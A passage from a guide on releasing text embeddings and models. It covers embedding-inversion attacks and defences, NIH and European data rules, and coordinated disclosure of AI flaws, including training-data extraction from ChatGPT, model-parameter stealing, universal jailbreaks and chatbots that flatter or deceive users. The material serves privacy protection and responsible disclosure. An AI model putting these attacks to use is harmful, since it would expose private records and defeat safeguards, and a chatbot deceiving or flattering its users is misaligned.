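| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related instructions are chatbot prompts containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not patient records. Many probably follow the same few patterns, which would make them easier to reconstruct. The study also has no control that runs the attack without the right vector, so its results don't show how much of the text the inversion model would have produced anyway. The model could hardly have reproduced nearly half of 800 sentences that way, but it may well have filled in the last few words of many from stock phrases.

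Exact matching can also understate the leak. In one of Elaasar and Lopes's examples, a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults was reconstructed as a question about its symptoms and treatment. This doesn't count as an exact match, but the attacker has still learned the disease. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details, which is what a team with personal data most needs to know.

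### What the rate would mean for 10,000 vectors

Suppose a team releases vectors for 10,000 similar health questions, computed with text-embedding-3-small. At the measured rate, an attacker would recover 10,000 × 0.474 = 4,740 of the questions exactly. The attacker could often tell which ones by embedding each reconstruction and checking whether the result almost exactly matches the released vector.

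With a sample of 800, the standard error is √(0.474 × 0.526 / 800), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 4,400 to 5,100 questions. That range covers only sampling error. Elaasar and Lopes trained each inversion model once, and another training run could give a different rate. An attacker who used more than five rounds or more than one candidate might also do better, given how much the extra candidates added in 2023.

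The choice of embedding model matters more than sampling error. The same calculation gives 3,160 questions for mistral-embed and 1,480 for GTR-base. This is not a reliable ranking of how private the models are, because a different attack might reverse the order.

Longer texts are also harder to reconstruct. Both studies found that 8% of 81-token texts could be recovered exactly with the older OpenAI model, so the attacker would recover about 800 of 10,000. In the rerun by Seputis and colleagues, reconstructions of questions of about 16 tokens scored 95 on BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 100, while those of news and scientific texts of about 128 tokens scored between 8 and 15. Long documents may still be exposed, because search systems usually cut them into passages and embed each one, so a long medical file may reach the public as dozens of short texts. Even a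 badly garbled reconstruction of a hospital letter can contain the diagnosis.

### Whether a secret embedding model still protects anything

Since vec2text has to run the embedding model, a team might release the vectors without naming the model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reviewed the main inversion attacks and found that all of them need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

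They also showed how to identify the model behind a search system without seeing any vectors. The attacker sends odd queries, such as random letters, and rules out any candidate model that would retrieve different documents from those the system returns. The method assumes that the documents are public and that the right model is among the candidates. A published dataset reveals more than a search system does, including the length of its vectors, which is 768 numbers for GTR-base, 1,024 for mistral-embed and 1,536 for text-embedding-3-small.

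*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need to identify the model that produced the embeddings. Its method, vec2vec, relies on different embedding models arranging texts in similar patterns. In any good model, for example, two questions about asthma lie close together and far from a question about football, even though the numbers in the vectors differ between models. A program can therefore learn to translate vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one by matching the overall patterns, without any text embedded by both. The attacker can then apply tools built for the known model to the translated vectors.

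For the best pairs of models, every translated vector lay closer to its counterpart than to any other vector in a batch of 8,192. An attacker could therefore link records across two datasets even if their owners had used different models. Medical records were harder to match, because Jha and colleagues had trained the translator on questions and Wikipedia text. Between 1% and 100% of the translated medical vectors lay closest to their counterparts, depending on the pair of models.

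Translation also lost information. Jha and colleagues tried to infer patients' diseases by picking the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions. For translations between models with different architectures, at least one pick was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% when the attacker had the right model. Text reconstructed from translated vectors revealed something about as many as 80% of 50 sampled corporate emails, but only for some pairs of models, and a language model judged what counted as revealing.

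The attack needs a large collection of vectors. Jha and colleagues tested one pair of models, varying the number of vectors available from the unknown model. With 10,000 vectors, only 1% of translations were matched to the correct counterpart. This rose to 81% with 50,000 vectors and 92% with a million. The team in the earlier example would have been fairly safe from this version of the attack if it had kept its model secret, but a team with five times as many vectors would not. The attack has also become easier to run. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or exceeded the original's accuracy with a simple linear transformation that runs on an ordinary processor and needs 60,000 samples instead of two million.

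*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a related defence, which disguises the vectors by multiplying each by a secret factor. If the factor is a single number, it changes a vector's length but not its direction. Elaasar and Lopes's attack would undo this change, because it first rescales every vector to length one.

Keeping the model secret therefore still offers some protection, mostly to small collections of specialised text. In a research release, that protection does not justify the secrecy, because without the model other scientists cannot embed new texts for comparison or check how the team computed the vectors. Sensitive text needs protection that works even when the attacker knows the model.

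### Adding noise, and what it costs

The defense usually proposed is noise, meaning small random changes to the numbers in each vector. Morris and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Seputis and colleagues confirmed that the right amount defeats vec2text while only slightly reducing search quality. Noise works because vec2text's corrector relies on the difference between the target vector and the vector of its current guess. As the guess improves, that difference shrinks until it is small compared with the noise.

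An attacker can prepare for noise, however. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to clean the vectors before inverting them. On short texts embedded with GTR-base, vec2text scored 62.5 on BLEU without noise. The standard amount of noise cut this to 13.5 for an attacker who ignored it and 19.2 for one who only trained vec2text on noisy vectors. With the cleaning model, the score rose to 48.8, so the noise removed about a fifth of the attacker's score, rather than the nearly four fifths it removed when the attacker ignored it. When the noise was doubled, the attacker still scored 39.7 using a cleaning model trained on the lower amount.

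Wang and colleagues' attacker never sees a clean vector from the target system. Someone attacking a published dataset would often have an advantage over that attacker, because they could run a public embedding model themselves, add noise to its output and train on the matching clean and noisy vectors.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents ZSinvert, an attack that searches for a text with a matching vector and doesn't need an inversion model trained for each embedding model. Adding noise to the embeddings doesn't stop it unless there is enough noise to make retrieval worse too. Its reconstructions tend to convey the meaning of the original text rather than the wording, and in Wang and colleagues' tests they shared very few phrases with the originals. They are therefore less likely to expose a password than a diagnosis.

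A team can add more noise, but then the vectors become less useful. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a system meant to limit this loss. It takes a list of sensitive words, learns which positions in the vector change when those words are removed from a text, and adds most of the noise there. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) instead trains a program to choose the direction in which to change the vector, rewarding it for hiding personal information while keeping the vector close to the original. Seputis and colleagues tested a simpler method, rounding each number in the vector to one of 256 levels.

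| Protection | Task | Attacker's success, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise (Tsai and colleagues) | Judging sentence similarity | 60% → 22% of sensitive words | 74 → 61 |
| SPARSE, same noise budget | Judging sentence similarity | 60% → 19% of sensitive words | 74 → 65 |
| SPARSE, less noise | Judging sentence similarity | 60% → 37% of sensitive words | 74 → 73 |
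| SPARSE, first noise budget | Searching financial texts | 77% → 32% of sensitive words | 34 → 23 |
| TextCrafter (Tang and colleagues) | Classifying news | 32% → 0% of texts exactly | 86% → 74.5% accuracy |
| Rounding (Seputis and colleagues) | Searching for counterarguments | BLEU 59 → 19 | 28 → 28 |

SPARSE clearly improves on uniform noise, but not by enough to change the decision for sensitive data. At a setting that barely affects usefulness, the attacker still recovers more than a third of the sensitive words. At the stronger setting, the quality of financial search falls by about 30%. On hospital notes, SPARSE reduced the recovery of patients' diseases from 70% to 18% and of their sex from 88% to 28%, but this still leaves many patients exposed.

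Concentrated noise also mainly protects what the team listed. When Tsai and colleagues protected the names of weekdays, recovery of those words fell by 76%, but recovery of unrelated words fell by only 12%. They warn that the method can give "a false sense of security" and that groups or attributes missing from the list may be less protected.

Rounding appears to reduce usefulness very little in the table, but Seputis and colleagues caution that an attacker could train for it, as Wang and colleagues later did for noise. Some results are more encouraging. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) reduces each embedding to a short binary code and then adds calibrated noise, and both steps made inversion harder. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), inversion recovered no meaningful words from noisy vectors that each blended four tokens. These designs deserve testing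 by people who want to break them. Until then, there is reason for caution, because plain noise looked sufficient in 2023 but much weaker by August 2026.

### A test to run before release

Published rates vary so much with the model, the text and the attack that a team has to measure its own. It can start by setting aside several hundred random records and a separate sample of the most sensitive ones, and keeping both out of the attack's training data. It should report results for each kind of text separately, because an average can hide a high rate for one kind. For text-embedding-3-small, the average over Elaasar and Lopes's five categories would have been about 23%, but the rate for health questions was 47.4%.

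The team then attacks the vectors in the exact form it plans to release. If it plans to add noise, it must train the attack on noisy vectors. An inversion model should match the length of the texts, for the reason Seputis and colleagues found. The team should also test simple attacks. Against SPARSE at the stronger setting, a small program that only checks whether individual words are present found 30% of the sensitive words, while vec2text found 19%.

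Training the models is the most expensive part of an inversion attack. Once Elaasar and Lopes had trained theirs, attacking 800 texts embedded with text-embedding-3-small took about 55 minutes on one graphics card. A team without the budget to train can use a search attack such as ZSinvert. If the embedding model is commercial, both attacks send their guesses to its provider, and a successful guess is a copy of the private text. The team needs permission to share that text with the provider, or an embedding model it can run itself.

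To add the control that the commercial study lacked, the team shuffles the vectors so that each is paired with the wrong record, then runs the attack again. Anything the attack still recovers comes from stock phrases rather than the vectors.

The team should count not only exact matches but also how often the attack recovers names, places, diagnoses and other details that could hurt someone. To test whether the embeddings can be linked to people, the team can embed texts that an outsider might have, such as public posts by the same people, and check how often the nearest vector belongs to the right person.

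The last step is to convert the rates into numbers of people. Even if an attack recovers none of 800 randomly chosen records, the true rate could be as high as about 3/800, or 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence. In a release of 10,000 records, that is up to 37.

A successful attack is strong evidence against release. If the attacks fail, the team has learned only that those attacks did not work, and nobody can recall the vectors when a better one appears. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* concludes that embeddings need the same protection as the documents they encode, which seems the right starting point for any text whose exposure would harm someone. Even if every attack fails, a data agreement or privacy law may still prohibit the release.

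The team can share **unaltered vectors** if the texts are already public or could responsibly be made public. **Noisy vectors** suit modestly sensitive texts when recipients need only approximate similarities and an attack trained on noisy vectors recovers little that matters. The team should release one fixed noisy copy, because recipients could average several copies with fresh noise, and averaging four halves the noise.

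If others mainly need to check the paper's claims, **summary statistics** may be enough, such as recovery rates by category or average similarities between groups. The groups have to be large, because an average over two records does little to hide either one. The remaining option is to share **only the code that computes the embeddings**. Researchers who can obtain the texts under their own permissions can then recreate the vectors without the team distributing anything personal. This works badly if the texts are unavailable or a provider has withdrawn the embedding model.

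## Checking data agreements and privacy law

Researchers usually sign an agreement before they receive medical or genetic data. Its terms can forbid or require a release, which can settle the decision before anyone weighs benefits against harms. For example, users of MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records, promise to publish the code behind their results. Privacy law also applies, even to data that a team collected from public web pages without signing an agreement.

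### The NIH notice of March 2025

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps human genomic data in controlled-access repositories. The best known, dbGaP, links participants' genetic data to information about their health. A researcher applies to use particular datasets for one described project, and the researcher's institution signs a Data Use Certification. Approval lasts a year and is renewable.

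NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) applies these terms to generative models, which produce new text, images or, in this field, genetic sequences. The notice covers human genomic data from the controlled-access repositories and the information that comes with it, but not genomes that a team collected itself or downloaded from an open database.

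NIH counts a generative model trained on the controlled data, including the model's parameters, as a "data derivative". Researchers may still train such a model if NIH has approved the use. They may share it only with collaborators who also have NIH's approval, however little data the model leaks. They must delete it when the project closes, but they can renew an expiring project to keep using it.

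The notice also forbids entering the data into public generative AI tools. An embedding service may not count as one, but the agreement separately forbids sharing the data with anyone not named in the approved request. A team that sends genomic records to a commercial provider to compute embeddings could therefore break the terms before it has anything to release.

Under the agreement, attack researchers also may not try to identify participants, directly or indirectly, unless an ethics board has approved a protocol that allows it. An unapproved attempt is a breach even if the team publishes nothing. NIH can respond to a breach by cutting off access to all its controlled genomic datasets.

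### Whether an embedding is a data derivative

The agreement defines a data derivative as data derived from controlled-access datasets from NIH's repositories. Its examples are single nucleotide polymorphisms, which are one-letter differences in DNA, and imputed datasets, in which a program has filled in missing genetic data by statistical inference. NIH can designate other kinds, as it did with generative models.

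Embeddings are not on the list, but a vector computed from a participant's record is derived from that record in the ordinary sense of the word. A team should therefore treat it as a data derivative unless NIH says otherwise in writing.

The definition is awkward to apply because it has no lower limit. Taken literally, it would include an average over 10,000 genomes, yet the same agreement strongly encourages researchers to publish their findings.

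| Artefact made from controlled genomic data | Likely position under NIH's terms |
|---|---|
| Generative model or its weights | A data derivative, because the notice names it |
| Imputed genomes | A data derivative, because the agreement names them |
| One embedding per participant | Almost certainly a data derivative under the general definition |
| Model that only classifies or computes embeddings | Unclear |
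| Average over a large group | Usually publishable as a finding |
| Code that contains no data | Not restricted as a derivative |

The fourth row is the hardest. The notice does not define "generative", and some DNA models learn by predicting hidden letters in a sequence but are then used only to compute embeddings. A model that classifies patients by disease is not generative in the usual sense, though it can also reveal who was in its training data. NIH named generative models specifically, which suggests that it did not think the general definition obviously covered every model, but this is a weak reason to publish one.

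What a team may keep after close-out is also somewhat unclear. The agreement lets an institution retain encrypted copies of the minimum data needed to support published findings, but the notice bars researchers from keeping a generative model. A team that expects someone to question its results would do better to renew the project. It could also ask NIH to take the model, since the agreement provides for moving derivatives into an NIH repository before close-out if NIH requests this in writing.

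### From a temporary pause to a draft policy

NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), issued on 30 May, called the bar a pause and attributed it to the risk that generative models memorise and leak their training data. The agency asked for comments by 16 July on the size of this risk and on techniques that reduce it, and promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share models. It has since published the responses and lists them in *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*.

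The next proposal, a draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December 2025, covers which human data need controlled access and does not mention generative models. It would apply to all NIH-supported research that generates or derives human data, including data that a funded team collects itself. It lists 11 protected types, among them genomic data, personal health data, images of the face or head, and locations precise to within 1,000 metres. A team could share these types openly only if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the team's institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised open sharing.

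The draft does not name embeddings either, but two of its definitions could cover them. Biometric identifiers include the templates that a recognition system creates from a face or voice, which in modern systems are normally embeddings. Personal health data includes any information that "indicates, reveals, or describes" a person's health. An embedding of a clinical note would seem to fit if an attacker can invert it and link the result to a patient.

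One proposal in the draft could serve as a template for generative AI. An imputation server takes a partial genome from a user, fills the gaps using other people's genomes and returns the result. NIH asked whether approved researchers might run such servers on controlled data. The researchers would have to protect the data against attacks designed for these servers and meet NIH's security standards, and a federal agency would have to fund or operate the server. Outsiders could then use a tool built from the data without receiving a copy of the data. NIH has not proposed this for generative models.

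Comments on the draft closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH (2026) published them in April. NIH does not appear to have adopted a final version. The bar on sharing generative models, announced in March 2025, apparently still stood in August 2026. NIH slides from March 2026 repeat it, and the notice's web page showed no replacement in August. NIH's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed no newer guidance on sharing models at the end of August, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the March 2025 notice.

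NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) extends the terms for developers, who build tools and infrastructure with controlled data, to NIH's controlled-access repositories generally, including those outside the genomic policy. Developers may not share derivatives without approval and must destroy them at close-out. The terms contain no exception for checking published results.

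### When European law treats a model or an embedding as personal data

NIH's rule depends on where the training data came from, whereas European law is concerned with what someone could learn about a person from the artefact. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

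The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, applied this definition to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not.

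National authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They look at how the developer selected and cleaned the training data, whether the training method limits memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. They also consider who can access the model, so one that anybody can download needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can query. An authority may reject a developer's claim of anonymity solely because the developer kept no record of the tests. If the model is not anonymous, publishing it counts as processing personal data, which requires a legal basis. Processing health or genetic data also requires a further exception.

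A generative model trained on NIH data might therefore count as anonymous in Europe, if the evidence were good enough, and still be impossible to share under NIH's terms.

The Board's test protects only the people in the training data. An inversion model trained on harmless public text could pass easily and still expose the private messages of everyone whose embeddings leak. The GDPR may restrict what a person does with that model, but a team can't rely on the anonymity test to decide whether to release it.

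The opinion concerns models, so a team with a collection of embeddings has to use the general definition of personal data. An embedding of a patient's message is personal data for the hospital that holds the original, because it relates to the patient and the hospital can identify them. Whether it is also personal data for someone else was less clear until September 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and sent them to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that whether such data are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned.

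By that reasoning, embeddings could be personal data for the hospital but not for an approved laboratory that has no way to invert or link them. Open publication is different because the recipients include people with inversion tools and other datasets to compare. Even if someone recovers the text, it may not identify anyone. A reconstructed question about diabetes identifies a person only if it contains a name or an unusual detail, or if somebody can match it to a known person's writing.

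The definition may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar recipient-based approach to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In February 2026 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged legislators not to adopt it.

### Models trained on hospital records

MIMIC contains de-identified records from patients at a Boston hospital. PhysioNet, a repository run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the data to researchers who complete training in research ethics and sign an agreement. They may not share their access or try to identify anyone.

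Under PhysioNet's guidance, researchers should treat derived datasets and models as sensitive and, if they want to share them, do so through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original records. This would include embeddings of the notes. The arrangement is stricter than open release but much looser than NIH's, because any researcher who qualifies for the source data can obtain the model without joining the project that made it.

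A team that has attacked a model trained on MIMIC may decide that its attack code is too dangerous to release, but it has already promised to put the code used to produce its published results in a repository open to researchers. The team should raise this conflict with PhysioNet before submitting the paper.

These terms affected an early attempt to measure the leakage. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), by Lehman, Jain and colleagues, tested whether an attacker could recover patients' names and conditions from a clinical language model. MIMIC's notes have no names, and the team could not look up the real ones, so they filled the gaps with invented names. They then trained versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, on the altered notes and tried to get the models to connect each name with the right illness. Simple attacks did not meaningfully recover these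 connections.

Lehman and colleagues warned that stronger attacks might succeed, and released their code and models so others could try. Their result is now mainly of historical interest, because BERT is small by current standards and learned to fill in missing words rather than write long passages. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from much larger generative models, including the one behind ChatGPT. NIH cited their work when it asked for comments on its pause.

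### Researchers' objections and policymakers' reasons

Researchers mainly object that NIH's draft policy sorts data by type instead of by risk. The American Medical Informatics Association, which represents more than 6,000 health data specialists, argues in its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026) that the danger of re-identification depends on what other data someone can link to a record, the safeguards and the intended use. AAMC (2026), an association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals, also objected to the lack of a risk-based approach and to the burden on institutions. Brain-imaging researchers, who have a strong tradition of open data, opposed the limits on sharing scans, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy*.

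The same complaint applies even more strongly to the NIH ban on generative models. Some training methods mathematically limit how much any one person's record can influence a model, but NIH treats a model trained that way the same as one that reproduces its training data.

The ban also makes results harder to reproduce. A scientist at another university can examine a model only as a collaborator with NIH's approval. The agreement requires outside collaborators to apply under the same project title and description as the original team, so an independent check must formally be part of the original project. After close-out, there is no model left to examine. AMIA asked NIH to support reproducible AI work explicitly and to clarify whether secure computing environments satisfy the policy.

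Policymakers have reasons for a simple rule. Participants gave their data on the understanding that NIH would control access, and Falvella (2026), the agency's chief information officer, cites their trust as the reason for strict security. NIH also faces pressure over national security. A Justice Department rule restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries, Congress told NIH to consider such risks in its genomic policies, and the Government Accountability Office recommended closer monitoring of researchers' compliance. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, urged NIH to protect its genomic repositories from the Chinese government.

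A rule based on measured leakage would be harder to administer, because someone would have to choose the tests and check the results. A model that passed could also prove vulnerable to a later attack, after copies had already circulated. These problems were a good reason for a pause in March 2025, but they are a weaker reason to keep the ban this long without the promised guidance, especially for recipients already approved to use the same genomes. Those recipients could learn little about participants from the model that they couldn't learn from the data, and PhysioNet already lets researchers share models on roughly that basis.

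### Questions for the data provider

A team should send data providers its questions in writing before it trains anything, because a refusal at that stage wastes much less work. For genomic data from several countries, it needs an answer from each provider. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), for example, is Britain's own guidance on making such data available to approved users.

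- Do the terms cover derived data, and does that include embeddings, model weights, synthetic records and logs of model outputs?
- At what group size does a summary stop being derived data and become a publishable finding?
- May the team train a model on the data? Does the answer change if the model only classifies records or computes embeddings?
- May it send records to a commercial AI provider, and must that provider delete them afterwards?
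- May it run attacks that try to reconstruct records or identify people, and whose approval does it need first?
- Who may receive a trained model: the public, anyone with approval for the same data, or only named collaborators?
- Would evidence of low leakage change that answer, and which tests would the provider accept?
- What must the team delete when the project ends, and could the provider hold a copy for people who want to verify the results?
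- Do the terms require the team to publish its code, and can the provider waive this for an attack tool?
- What did participants agree to, and does European law protect any of them?
- If the rules change after a release, what happens to the copies that other researchers already have?

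## Notifying those who can fix the problem

Before publishing, a machine learning team has to decide whom to warn. It can follow most of the usual process for disclosing software flaws, but it first has to ask whether anyone can fix the problem, because delaying publication only helps if someone can use the time to fix it.

### Deciding whether the finding is fixable

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its rules on this question. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, divides what its researchers find into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

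A **security vulnerability** is a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious actors could soon use to do concrete harm, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. This covers ordinary software holes and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safety rules on many subjects at once. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability before telling the public.

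A **behavioural flaw** is a problem with how a model acts, such as flattering its users, deceiving them or producing hate speech. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about such flaws. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime.

The distinction between behavioural flaws and vulnerabilities is not based on severity. Transluce counts the sexual grooming of minors by a chatbot as a behavioural flaw, and few vulnerabilities are worse. But a report of this behaviour is of little use to attackers and very useful to parents choosing a product, so withholding it for 60 days could leave more children exposed.

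Some privacy attacks fit neither category. Embedding inversion has no specific fix, so it fails the third condition for a vulnerability, but it isn't really a matter of behaviour either. A team with such a finding can ask each party Transluce's case-by-case questions separately. The company that makes the embedding model may be unable to do anything in two months, while a hospital that left its vector database open to the internet can close it the same day.

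### Finding everyone affected

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, described an attack that recovers the last layer of a commercial language model through ordinary paid queries. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several popular services that were not vulnerable, because a variant of the attack might work there. This is sensible in machine learning research, where a small change to a method often makes it work on another system.

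A team studying embeddings should notify the model's provider, the makers of the database software and any operator whose exposed vectors it came across. It should also notify the data provider if the attack succeeded on records obtained under an agreement.

The FLARE-AI survey of reporting systems found that working out where to send a report can take longer than writing it. A new European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, may help. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, it requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear policy on how to report vulnerabilities. The standard is not binding by itself, but HackerOne, which sells vulnerability-reporting services, expects it to influence regulators, auditors and buyers.

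### Permission to test, and protection for researchers

Some attacks can only be demonstrated on a company's live product, and running them may breach its terms of service. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before extracting parameters from its models, worked with the company to confirm that the method was effective, and then deleted all the data associated with the attack. OpenAI's confirmation also made the result more credible, because no outsider could have compared the extracted parameters with the real ones.

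A company can refuse permission, so researchers ask for safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test the company's systems in good faith and follow its rules. Transluce gives developers a reason to offer this, because it may withhold advance notice from any developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.

A researcher who expects a developer to sue has an understandable reason not to notify it. But the developer's users, who had no say in its legal policy, then lose the protection of an early fix. The researcher could send the report through a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC before giving up on notification.

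AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, with full editorial control and robust protection against company interference. These terms would give little protection to a university team that has an ordinary customer account and has not been invited in.

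### What to put in the report

Two large AI developers have published rules for reporting flaws they find in other people's software, and a research team that finds such a flaw is in the same position. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a report typically contains a summary of the impact, the affected versions and steps for reproducing the problem, or a proof of concept where possible. A security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it. OpenAI prefers to use a security email address or a private reporting channel, and avoids public bug trackers by default.

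Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes extra steps for reporting flaws found by AI. The company generally has a human researcher confirm each finding, labels the report as AI-assisted and includes a candidate patch if it has one. Before sending many findings to one project, it tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain.

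A report on a machine learning attack should also state the exact model version and date, the settings, the number of attempts and the success rate for each kind of input. Without these details, the recipient may try the attack five times, see it fail and close the case. The team should leave out any personal information that the attack recovered, such as a patient's name, or include only the minimum needed to prove the point, because it could leak from the recipient's security inbox.

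### Setting a deadline

Transluce generally waits no longer than 60 days to publish after notifying the developer of a vulnerability in a publicly available system. It will wait longer by mutual agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. According to its policy, Transluce keeps the freedom to publish so that it can pursue and share good-faith research, and so that developers are accountable and have an incentive to make repairs. Developers would have much less incentive if they could postpone publication by not answering.

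OpenAI's policy sets no strict timeline. OpenAI first discloses a flaw privately, and usually publishes it only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It may publish without consent in some circumstances, for example if attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor does not respond. These terms are considerate towards a volunteer who maintains a small program, but a research team that offered them to a large AI company would give the company control over when the paper appeared.

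By contrast, Anthropic is shortening its disclosure period. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, instead of 90. If a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator and still publish when the period ends. AI security company HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* also treats a vendor as unresponsive after 15 days and provides for publication after 45.

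| Organisation | Usual time before publication | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | At most 60 days | More time by mutual agreement, if the developer is trying to fix the flaw |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or on release of a patch if that comes sooner | 14 more days on request if a fix is in progress; 7 days in total if attackers already exploit the flaw, with a possible 7 more |
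| OpenAI | No fixed period | Publication usually needs the vendor's consent |
| HiddenLayer, for unresponsive vendors | 45 days | Applies after 15 days without acknowledgement |

No single disclosure deadline suits every machine learning flaw. A provider can switch off a risky feature of its interface in days, but retraining a model may take months. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends 60 to 90 days, which is a reasonable starting point for a flaw that needs more than a change of settings. The team should state the deadline in its first message and say what would lead it to change the date. It should also check the rules of the conference where it plans to submit, since NeurIPS, for example, has its own disclosure rule.

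### The ChatGPT extraction of 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* how they made ChatGPT emit text it had memorised in training. They recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200 in query fees. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days, until 28 November, to publish. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models in the study, including Meta's LLaMA.

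The 50 days between discovery and notification look long. The team presumably spent some of that time proving that the output was training data, which it did by matching the output against nine terabytes of web text. A report sent on the second day would have described a chatbot producing odd text, and OpenAI might have ignored it.

In early August, before OpenAI received the report, several independent researchers found the same underlying exploit and discussed it in public, without realising that the text it produced came from the training data. The embargo could therefore no longer keep the exploit secret. It still protected the knowledge that the exploit exposed memorised and possibly private text, which was probably more useful to an attacker.

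Nasr and colleagues concluded after the 90 days that it was safe to publish. As far as they could tell, the ChatGPT attack did not work on any other production model they had tested, so OpenAI alone could largely fix the problem.

### Retesting and publishing

The team that reported a flaw is usually best placed to test a vendor's claim to have fixed it. This is harder for a model than for a program, because a provider can block the exact prompts in the report and leave every close variant working. Transluce therefore sometimes withholds part of its evidence, such as a subset of its attack strings, so that it can later verify whether the developer has fixed the wider issue.

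Suppose a team has 400 prompts that exploit a flaw. It could send 100 to the provider and keep 300 to test any fix. If the provider announces a fix and the 100 prompts stop working, but 120 of the other 300 still succeed, the provider has patched the examples without fixing the underlying flaw. If all 300 fail, the success rate for similar prompts is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence, though an attacker could still find a different kind of prompt that works.

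Fixes can also be partial by design. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The team published the method. The paper's abstract gives the internal widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048, but omits that of gpt-3.5-turbo, although the team had recovered it exactly. Leaving out such a number barely hinders other scientists, because they can check the method on open models whose dimensions are public.

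Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch exists before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. This delay makes sense when thousands of organisations each have to update their own copy, but less so for a model that runs on the provider's servers, where one change reaches every customer at once.

### Flaws that many models share

Software flaws of this kind have always been awkward to handle, and AI makes them more common because so many products are built on so few models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, discusses a frontier-model jailbreak that took experts six hours to develop. It argues that one such finding may affect hundreds of millions of people downstream, and that intake forms, severity scores and disclosure timelines were not designed for findings with such wide effects.

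If a team thinks a vulnerability will transfer to other systems, it has to weigh limiting who knows about it against telling enough people to get it fixed. Transluce may share the details with other developers who are likely to be affected and with platforms that host the systems. Anthropic aims to give every affected maintainer the information and support they need before an ecosystem-wide finding becomes public. This is generous, but it can be slow, and each additional recipient could leak the details.

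A team can limit the risk by notifying providers in rounds. It first tells the few whose models it has attacked successfully and asks them to confirm the flaw. It then sends the others a shorter notice that lets them test their own systems but doesn't include the finished tool. The team should give every provider the same publication date. Otherwise, the provider with the longest extension decides how long the other providers' customers remain uninformed, or the first provider to announce a fix reveals the flaw to attackers who can use it elsewhere.

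When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can correct the next version but cannot recall existing copies. Notification still helps companies that run the model, because they can add filters or replace it. The team should base its deadline on how long those companies need to act rather than wait for the developer's next version.

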